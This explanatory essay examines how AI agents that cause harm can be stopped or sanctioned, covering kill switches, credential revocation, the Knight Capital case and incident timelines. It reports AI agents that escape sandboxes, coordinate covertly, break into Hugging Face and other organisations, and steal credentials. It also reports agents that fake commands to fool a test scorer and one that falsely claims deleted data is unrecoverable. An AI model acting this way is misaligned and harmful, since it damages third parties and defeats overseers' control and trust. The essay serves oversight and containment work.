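# Whether Sanctions or Shutdown Can Constrain AI Agents That Have Done Harm

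## What counts as constraining an AI agent

An AI agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so that it can act over many steps with little supervision. The model is usually a large language model, the kind that also runs chatbots. It becomes an agent by running in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating these steps until it has finished the task or needs a person's input. Businesses use agents to write software, file expenses and answer customers.

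In July 2025 the press reported that, during a freeze on changes, a coding agent had deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then falsely reported that nobody could recover the data. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling one AI agent from another, cites the incident as an example of agents taking actions that no human authorised.

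Constraining an agent means limiting what it can do or changing what it is likely to do. People usually propose shutting it down or punishing it. Both ideas come from dealing with offenders that have one body and stay in one place, whereas an AI agent has no body and can exist in multiple copies.

In a hypothetical case, a mail-order company runs a support agent on its website. The company rents access to the model from the developer, the organisation that trained it. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and it has given the agent written instructions and a key to the customer database. A customer asks the agent to close a duplicate account. The agent searches for other duplicates, matches names too loosely, and deletes the records of 6,000 customers. The newest backup is a week old, so the company loses a week of orders, and some customers can no longer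 prove their warranties.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. To work out who can stop the agent, it helps to divide it slightly differently, by who holds each part.

| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it | What that party can do after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
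| Model weights | The file of numbers that is the trained model | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded it | Retrain the model, withdraw it, or close one customer's account |
| Harness | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions | The deployer, or a vendor that sells ready-made agents | End the session, remove a tool, require human approval |
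| Credentials | The keys and passwords that open other systems to the agent | The deployer and the owners of those systems | Revoke them |
| Hardware | The chips and servers on which everything runs | A cloud provider or the developer; sometimes the user | Stop the machines |

Companies normally rent the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that builds its own support agent will therefore probably hold the harness but never the weights. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, places the harness between the model's output and the outside world. The model only proposes an action, such as a deletion, and the harness determines whether it is carried out. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026),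 guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval before irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data. The mail-order company had not switched on any such approval.

Credentials are the easiest part to take away if the agent has its own, but often it does not. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat an agent as a separate identity. If the mail-order company's billing software uses the same database key as the support agent, revoking that key also stops the billing.

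Hardware is the part that corresponds least closely to the agent, though it is what people have in mind when they talk about pulling the plug. Arbel and colleagues point out that a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips in different parts of the world. Those chips also serve other customers, so no hardware is dedicated to the support agent unless the company runs an open-weight model on its own server.

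The customer who typed the request can close the chat window. This may end the conversation, but it will not cancel a command that has already reached the database.

### Instance, model and model family

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the same configured agent may run as thousands of instances at once. So "switch it off" can mean several things, some much more disruptive than others.

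An engineer at the company can end the instance that deleted the records. Nobody else would notice, but by itself this achieves little, because the next customer who opens a chat gets a new instance with the same weights, instructions and key. The company can also take down its support agent altogether, which ends all of the agent's instances. Most people would probably want this done that evening. Only the developer and the firms that host the model can switch off the model itself, and every other business that rents it would then lose its agents too, perhaps including a hospital.

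A model can also belong to a family, because developers and hobbyists routinely fine-tune existing models, training them further on a narrower task. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the resulting family as a tree. The root is a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned, and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights were its starting point. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also defines descent by inherited weights, so a model that only shares another's architecture or code does not count as its descendant.

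Real model families don't always form a tree, because people merge several models into one, which gives the child more than one parent. The definition also assumes a complete list of models with no missing generations, which nobody has for models at large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing them, and traces lines of descent through many generations. Models in the same family are significantly similar, so a fault in a parent may well appear in its children. Deleting the parent doesn't fix the children, because each descendant has its own file of weights, and for an open-weight model those files are on strangers' computers.

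"Punish it" raises the same difficulty and a new one. The instance that deleted the records has probably ended before anyone hears of the incident, and a penalty on the whole model would fall on thousands of instances that were doing something else. Whether such a penalty works depends on what the copies have in common, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's misdeeds, and only a penalty on both will have any effect. A sanction therefore has to fall on whoever shares the goals behind the misconduct, and nobody can yet say reliably which AI agents share goals. An agent may also start many copies of itself or hand work to models from other companies.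 On the philosopher David Chalmers's account, the offender in the support case was a single chat. He argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a person conversing with a language model is dealing with a virtual entity tied to that conversation's thread of memory, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware.

### Five purposes of a response to harm

Much of the disagreement about punishing or unplugging machines comes from running together aims that make different demands on the offender.

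Incapacitation prevents further harm by removing the ability to act. It requires nothing of the offender, so even a runaway lorry can be incapacitated. A company can incapacitate its AI agent completely by shutting it down, or partly by, for example, revoking its permission to delete customer records while still letting it read them.

Correction changes the offender so that it does not do the same thing again. The offender must be able to change its behaviour but need not understand why, and in this respect a machine may even be a better subject than a person. The company can rewrite the agent's instructions that same evening. Liu notes that editing a text file is often enough, with no retraining. Changing the weights requires the developer, and the agent may learn a narrower lesson than the trainer intended. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy that is scolded for urinating indoors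 and learns not to do it in the living room, but still does it in the bedroom. An agent retrained after this incident might leave customer records alone but still delete invoices.

Deterrence prevents harm by making the actor expect a penalty that outweighs the gain. It works only on an offender that pursues some goal, learns of the penalty before acting, would have that goal set back by it, and adjusts. The offender need not feel anything. Arbel and colleagues observe that even *E. coli* bacteria change course as nutrients and toxins shift around them. AI agents already work around missing tools and slow hardware, and Arbel and colleagues infer that a competent agent will also factor in a fine or a seizure of assets. The inference is plausible, but they support it with an online simulation for sceptical readers to try rather than measured results. Another obstacle is that, as Otsuka and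 colleagues note, agents by default carry no memory from one interaction to the next. Unless somebody writes last month's penalty into the instructions or the training, tomorrow's instance of the support agent will have no record of it.

Condemnation publicly declares that an act was wrong, both to the offender and to everyone else. It can succeed as a message to the victims and the public whatever the offender is like. Courts convict corporations, for example, which have no feelings. But it can succeed as a message to the offender only if the offender understands that it is being blamed. If the aim is to make the offender suffer for what it did, the offender must also be able to suffer. Condemnation is the only one of the five purposes for which the question of whether machines can feel is decisive, and Arbel and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside.

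Compensation repairs the victim's loss as far as money can. It needs a payer with assets, who need not be the one who did the harm. The support agent owns nothing. Otsuka and colleagues write that an AI agent has no legal personhood, meaning that it cannot hold rights and duties, own property or be sued in its own name. So the 6,000 customers will seek compensation from the mail-order company. The company may then try to recover the money from the developer or whoever sold it the harness, and its contracts may or may not help. IMDA holds that organisations which deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and advises them to agree in their contracts with suppliers how obligations are divided.

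Incapacitation, correction and deterrence can constrain the agent itself. Condemnation and compensation constrain it only indirectly, by giving the people behind it a reason to take more care.

### Two popular positions

The best-known statement on the subject comes from a photograph of a typed page, which says in capitals that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. People usually describe the page as an IBM training slide from 1979. It may well be genuine, but the evidence for its origin is thin and rests on one person's account. Willison (2025) collected the evidence in *A computer can never be held accountable*, a short post on a software blog. The picture seems to have first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet. The person who posted it said it came from internal IBM training in 1979, and had reportedly found the page among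 their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched several times and could not find the presentation, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further reference.

The argument on the IBM page is worth considering whoever wrote it. Being accountable means answering for a decision and bearing its consequences, and a computer has no job, money or reputation of its own to lose. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, makes a related legal point in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, which is that the law of civil wrongs assumes a wrongdoer that responds to a court, and AI agents do not necessarily do so. The IBM page's conclusion implies that someone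 who can answer for a decision should make it. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, observes that organisations are instead using computers for high-stakes decisions in more and more fields. Bonderud quotes a consultant, Guy Pearce, who says that accountability then tends to be shared among everyone, which often means that no one is accountable.

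The other position is that people can always shut an agent down, because it is software running on machines that need electricity somebody pays for. On this view, it hardly matters whether an agent can understand a penalty, because its owner can end it. Many people hold both positions, and the two fit together well. For example, SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) says that an AI agent has no moral standing to be punished, and that the purpose of restricting or removing one is to protect everybody else.

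This view seems right for incapacitation and correction, and nothing in the argument about accountability contradicts it. Arbel and colleagues disagree with it about deterrence. They think that owners often cannot foresee or supervise what their agents do, so the law will need some way to act on the agents directly. They also doubt that the power to shut an agent down is as useful as it sounds. The human in charge always has "nominal control" and can review each step or shut the agent down, but in practice most software engineers let the agent carry on and step in only if they dislike the result. At the mail-order company, the deletion may have taken a few seconds, with nobody watching. Shutting the agent down would have prevented a second deletion but would not have restored the 6,000 records. Shutdown also requires someone who is able to do it and remembers that the agent exists. Weinstock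 describes agents that were given a task in the past and are still running with no one in charge of them, and compares them to stray dogs.

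## How a running agent is stopped

An agent stops when its loop stops, or when the loop loses something it needs, such as the model, a password or a network connection. Usually several people can stop an agent, and they often work for different organisations. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options by level, owner and action. The level is the layer of technology where someone intervenes, from chips and buildings to the software and networks an agent acts through. The owner is whoever has technical control of the switch, who may not be the developer. The action is what the owner does at that level.

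The table applies this scheme to the mail-order company's support agent. The speeds are rough and exclude the time the owner takes to decide to act.

| Level | Who holds the control | How fast it works | What keeps running | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message telling the agent to stop | Anyone who can write to the agent | At the agent's next step, if it complies | Everything, if it doesn't | Nobody |
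| Ending the process | The deployer, or the vendor that hosts the harness | Seconds | Other instances, and commands already on their way | Other agents in the same process |
| Revoking credentials and payment access | The deployer, the owners of connected systems, the bank | Seconds to hours | The agent, with fewer tools | Any software that shares the key |
| Suspending the account or API key (the code that identifies a paying customer to the model's servers) | The developer or the cloud firm that rents out the model; usually also the deployer | Seconds, for new requests to the model | Scripts and scheduled jobs that need no model | Everything else the company runs on that account or key |
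| Stopping the model everywhere | The developer and every firm that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Any copies of the weights in other hands | Every business that rents the model |
| Cutting off chips or a data centre | The operator of the hardware | Seconds, once the operator has found the right machines | Instances in other data centres | Every customer on that hardware |
| Blocking network traffic | The deployer's network staff, internet providers, the system under attack | Seconds for one address | The agent, on its own machine | Anyone behind the blocked addresses |

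The rows run only roughly from narrow to broad, because each level has a wide range of its own. A network block can cover one address or many, as Feldgoise and colleagues note, and an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive mechanism that will end the incident. Whoever orders the stop also needs to know where the incident originates, who owns the right mechanism, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. These questions are easy to answer at the mail-order company, where a database administrator can take away the agent's right to delete, then watch the log for further deletions. An agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its deployer noticing is much harder to stop, and they think it may take several broad switches whose owners have to coordinate.

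Revoking an agent's credentials can take several steps. In Okta, a login-management service, administrators have to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that authorises it. Until they have disabled all three, the agent can keep obtaining new tokens, the temporary passes that open other systems. Tokens it already holds may keep working until they expire. According to *Suspend account*, a help page from the small vendor AgentValet, suspending all the agents on an account leaves their stored credentials and platform connections in place. AgentValet deliberately offers no button to reactivate them all at once, so somebody has to confirm that each agent is safe before it comes back.

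A company can also block an agent's tools without changing its keys. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a gateway, a server that relays an organisation's tool calls, with a toggle that makes it reject all of them. Sessions in progress fail at their next request. The toggle also blocks the gateway's human users, so it is better suited to an emergency than to a case where the company only suspects a problem.

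Some researchers want controls in the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips, limits on the connections between chips, and ways of classifying a data centre's work from external measurements. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, so that withholding the licence would cut off the computing power. Versions of this technology already exist, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Such controls make sense only for a system that nobody can stop at a narrower level, not for an incident like the deletion of 6,000 customer records.

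### Why a stop message is weaker than an outside control

A "stop" message is just more text for the model to read. The agent has to read it before acting again, and an agent that is waiting for a long database command may read nothing until the command has finished. The message also has to stay in the model's context, but harnesses often shorten a long history to fit the model's limits, which can remove the message. The agent has to accept that the sender has the authority to stop it, and a well-built support agent should be somewhat suspicious of customers who tell it to drop its instructions. Finally, the model has to comply, and some models in experiments have not done so.

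A control outside the agent can stop it without the model's cooperation. The harness can refuse to carry out any action the model proposes, or the developer's servers can reject the API key so that the model proposes nothing. But the control has to be out of the agent's reach. A coding agent often has the same permissions as the engineer who started it, and these may let it override the control by restarting a process or editing the harness's settings.

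The one advantage of a message over an abrupt stop is that it lets a cooperative agent finish or reverse its current step and list what it has done so far. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, advises customers to decide in advance what a soft stop and a hard stop mean for each critical agent, and to rehearse stopping and restarting an agent that is not in live use. It seems reasonable to send the message first and end the process a few seconds later, whatever the agent replies.

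### The kill switches on sale in 2026

Two products that companies could buy in 2026, from CrowdStrike and MuleSoft, work mainly by cutting an agent off from its model.

CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its own AI kill switch on 3 November. Its press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), claims that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the corporate network. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the product available that day only blocked the agent's access to its models through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the agent's computer soon, but gave no date, and was still developing controls for cloud services, identities, apps and browsers.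 CrowdStrike (2026) describes the launch as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. CNBC's *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that a person has to decide to cut the agent off, and that the agent's code stays where it is.

The product also has to detect the agent. CrowdStrike uses a sensor, a program installed on each monitored computer, to find agents, including "shadow" agents that staff run without the IT department's knowledge. An agent on a computer without a sensor could go undetected, and one that reaches its model without going through the gateway would presumably keep running.

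MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch sits in a similar place, which the company calls a model proxy. An operator can stop one request, one session, one agent instance or a whole customer account. MuleSoft argues that on most platforms the only alternative is to tear down the software environment the agent runs in, which also takes every healthy agent there offline. MuleSoft has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors, but the problem is real wherever agents share an environment.

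The switch needs a good deal of preparation. According to the product's manual, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a customer has to register each agent under a unique name and ID and link it to its proxies. The agent also needs an identity in the company's login system, so that each request shows which agent is calling and for whom. The customer then applies three policies to every proxy: one checks the identity, one flags suspicious behaviour and one blocks the agent. If the flagging and blocking policies identify agents differently, the agent flagged may not be the one blocked. If the customer adds no detection rules, the product forwards every request and detects nothing. The many organisations whose agents run on shared keys would have to replace those keys first.

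MuleSoft's launch announcement claims that a quarantined agent loses access to every proxy at once and has no alternative path. According to the manual, this is true only of proxies to which the customer has applied the kill-switch policy. Axios quotes the company as saying that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but neither the announcement nor the manual includes test results to support this. In coverage excerpted by Slashdot, analysts similarly say that the effectiveness of CrowdStrike's product will become clear only after extensive use in live systems.

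Some switches are narrower and can therefore work without a person. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that stops an agent when the same record keeps triggering it. A badly configured trigger can make an agent process one incident five or more times a day, across dozens of records, and the customer pays each time. Software can easily recognise that pattern, but an agent deleting the wrong customers looks much like one deleting the right ones, so CrowdStrike and MuleSoft understandably have a human decide whether to stop it.

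### What a stop does not undo

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", according to Slashdot. It may prevent further actions, but it does not necessarily undo data access, system changes, messages sent or transactions already under way.

How much of this anyone can repair depends on arrangements outside the agent. A bank may or may not recall a payment, and deleted records can be restored only if somebody kept a recent copy. Some things the agent set up may also keep running after it stops. Suppose the support agent had also scheduled a script to remove duplicates every night. The company's server would run that script the next night without any model, deleting more customer records after everyone believed the incident was over. Sub-agents doing parts of the agent's work may be running as separate processes,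 perhaps on another company's model. If the agent has given a password to one of them or pasted it into an e-mail, stopping the agent does not revoke the password. Somebody has to go through the logs to find these scripts, sub-agents and passwords and disable each one separately.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do harm. If the agent has sent a refund but not yet recorded it, its replacement may well send the refund again.

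Industrial engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when instruments detect hazardous conditions. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these systems as the established form of emergency shutdown. Cutting the power is not enough, because a hot reactor can keep heating up without cooling. Engineers therefore work out in advance which state is safe and design the plant to reach it. For instance, when the power fails, one spring may close the fuel valve while another opens the cooling valve.

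An AI agent usually has no such state, since nobody knows in advance what it will be doing when it is stopped. The nearest equivalents are in the systems it acts on. A database can treat a group of changes as one transaction, which either completes or has no effect. A shop can hold refunds for an hour before paying them, or keep deleted records in a recycle bin for a month. These measures would have saved the 6,000 records if the company had set them up beforehand. MuleSoft claims that its restore function returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze, without manual data repair. Even if that is true, the function restores only the agent, not the database it has changed.

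### The arithmetic of delay

While people are working out what to do, the agent carries on. If it acts at a steady rate, and every action does harm, the total is:

harmful actions = rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until somebody notices. Decision time is how long people then take to choose a response, and execution time is how long the off switch takes to work. If an agent performs 20 harmful actions a minute, and detection takes 30 minutes, the decision 15 and execution 1, it performs 20 × 46 = 920 harmful actions before it stops. Of these, 600 happen before anyone notices, 300 while people decide and 20 while the switch is working. A switch that worked instantly would prevent only the last 20. Halving the detection time would prevent 300, and halving the agent's rate would prevent 460.

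The model is crude because agents can speed up or start copies of themselves, and one action can do a great deal of damage. The support agent, for example, may have deleted all 6,000 records with a single command. Still, the formula explains why vendors' claims of instant termination matter less than they seem to.

Detection is often the slowest part of stopping an agent, and there is no upper limit on how long it can take. In a risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic described testing its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught half of them in ten trials, and it caught only eight every time. A faster off switch doesn't help if nobody notices the attack. Alert settings can also add to the delay. By default, MuleSoft's detection policy waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent and the same kind of anomaly.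 If the person on duty misses the first alert, an agent acting 20 times a minute can perform another 1,200 actions before the second.

How long it takes to decide to stop an agent depends on who may act and what happens to them if they are wrong. OpenAI revised its procedure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 600 in that time. OpenAI told Axios that it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would remove most of the decision time, but every false alarm would then stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. MuleSoft instead argues that operators hesitate less if they can reverse a stop within seconds, and so can act on a suspicion.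 This seems right for a support agent, but it is less convincing where the pause itself does damage, for example halfway through moving a database.

### Knight Capital and limits that act first

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of a program for 45 minutes. The program was an order router that used no AI, but the case is the best-documented example of automated actions happening faster than the people in charge could respond. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

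The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg began sending small orders without registering that it had filled the large ones.

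From about 8:01 that morning, before any losses, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but the firm's monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

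Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router would probably have been quick, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its staff on when to do so.

But the commission mainly criticized Knight for having no adequate control at the last point before orders went to the market. US law already required one under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and explained in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside sensible bounds of price or size, or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker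 must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, even when a customer is doing the trading. The chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

A limit that stops orders automatically does not depend on how quickly anyone reacts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together. At the average pace at which those positions built up, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

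The deployer of an AI agent can set similar limits in the harness or in the systems the agent uses. If the mail-order company's database had capped deletions at 20 records per session, the agent could have deleted at most 20 records in response to the customer's request, even with nobody watching. But such limits need a quantity to restrict, such as the price or size of a share order. An agent also writes e-mails and edits documents, and a limit on the number of e-mails would not prevent the harm that a single e-mail to the wrong person can do.

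## How long it took to stop agents in real incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It took twelve days to stop them, even though OpenAI had almost every means of shutting them down: it had trained the models, deployed the agents and controlled the hardware.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the times to the minute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to read the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. It does not examine OpenAI's response, so the only account of that response is the company's own.

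### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and many agents that got one of these looked for a way to cheat. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to customers.

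There had been warnings. Agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were leaving each other messages on a server meant to supply them with software. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

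A week later the agents' traffic brought that server down. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and replaced it with a rebuilt server that blocked the known flaw. But according to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

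Early on Saturday 11 July, the agents first took data from Hugging Face's production servers. That afternoon they ran their own commands there, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. METR counted roughly 700 agents taking part.

Two things ended the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's incident responders did not knowingly cause either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped. The remaining agents continued, with less activity on the message board, and over the following night they joined Hugging Face's private network and copied its source code.

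Hugging Face then locked the agents out. The last action came at 14:14 on 13 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's own reconstruction by the IT firm noze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines while it still did not know which model was behind the attack. A victim can do this without help from the agents' operator, but it only cuts off access to the victim's systems, and the agents keep running. Some of them noticed that their keys no longer worked. One mistook the error for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

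OpenAI's tests were still running on 17 July when it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. At 12:03 on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. Over the next five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, took over one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent finally solved a task in the intended way. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the test. That day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and it became clear that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

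Some of the agents running on 19 July used a different internal model, which had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. They found a stolen signing key and code that the earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to gain administrator access. So ending the earlier agents' runs had not removed the access those agents had gained. Responders eventually deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

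Then OpenAI had to find every copy of the research model. By 23 July staff reported that all work involving that family of models had shut down, and they locked away the weights. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint (a saved version of the model) still in use, with little traffic, and shut it down.

### Recognition took longer than switching off

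| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access, 26 May | New test runs blocked, 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| Alert judged not to require a stop, 27 June | First runs stopped, 19 July | 22 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | New test runs blocked, 20 July | 12 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out, 13 July | About 2½ days |
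| Final alert, 19 July | First runs stopped, same day | 5½ hours |
| First runs stopped, 19 July | Last checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

Staff stopped the tests within about a day of understanding that something was wrong. Almost all of the delay came before that. The detection tool worked on 27 June and responders correctly identified the source, but they misjudged what the activity meant. Port scans and break-ins are expected during a hacking test, so they could easily be mistaken for the test going normally. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping that one run would probably not have been enough, since new agents rebuilt their message board within about a day of the tests resuming. The company would have had to keep the tests off until it understood what the agents were doing.

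Similarly, several of Hugging Face's security systems picked up signs of the attack, according to noze, but nobody connected them while it was going on, and the alerts did not get the priority they needed. When Hugging Face later gave its attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

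Even the transcripts are imperfect evidence. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 that METR examined, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were all small, obvious trials that seemed meant to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than people. But METR could not rule out having missed something subtler, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read and it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

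OpenAI's new 30-minute rule makes a pause the default, whereas on 27 June the default was to let the run continue. This change seems more important than the speed of the alarm. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag from its monitor, so a pause could still come an hour after the flag. OpenAI believes this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be right, but the security team was also alerted in June. Under the new rule, the June responders would have had to stop the run because the alarm was real. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every test of a given type across the company and automatically end a test if nobody answers the alert.

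### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. When it found signs that Claude models had reached the internet, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found among 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

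In all four cases the model's task was to break into a fictional target on a closed network. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models broke into real organisations' systems. Nobody at Anthropic or at Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, noticed at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either. The earliest of the first three cases, from April, went unnoticed for about three months, and the January case for about seven.

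Anthropic's fuller assessment in September explains how the runs ended. In none of the four it describes closely did a person step in.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloading user records and deleting an account. It stopped when the company's server no longer responded. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package within about an hour, but 15 machines had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

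An internal research model stopped on its own after recognising that it was attacking a real company. This was probably luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort because the task was now impossible, but the abort command didn't work because of a mistake in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. It stopped when it used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

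A working exit might have prevented this. Anthropic tested the idea by replaying the run of the internal research model, whose original target had also disappeared partway through, and telling the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns every time when the replay started as the target vanished, but it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when the replay started later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet it had found was real. An exit like this takes a deployer little effort to provide, but it has to be available before the agent is well into a workaround.

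In the replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. When the reminder came three turns earlier and Mythos 5 had continued the attack since then, it stopped 40% of the time.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. It has since tightened its monitoring and set security conditions for partners who test models without the usual safeguards. METR is to investigate independently. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the configuration mistake, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

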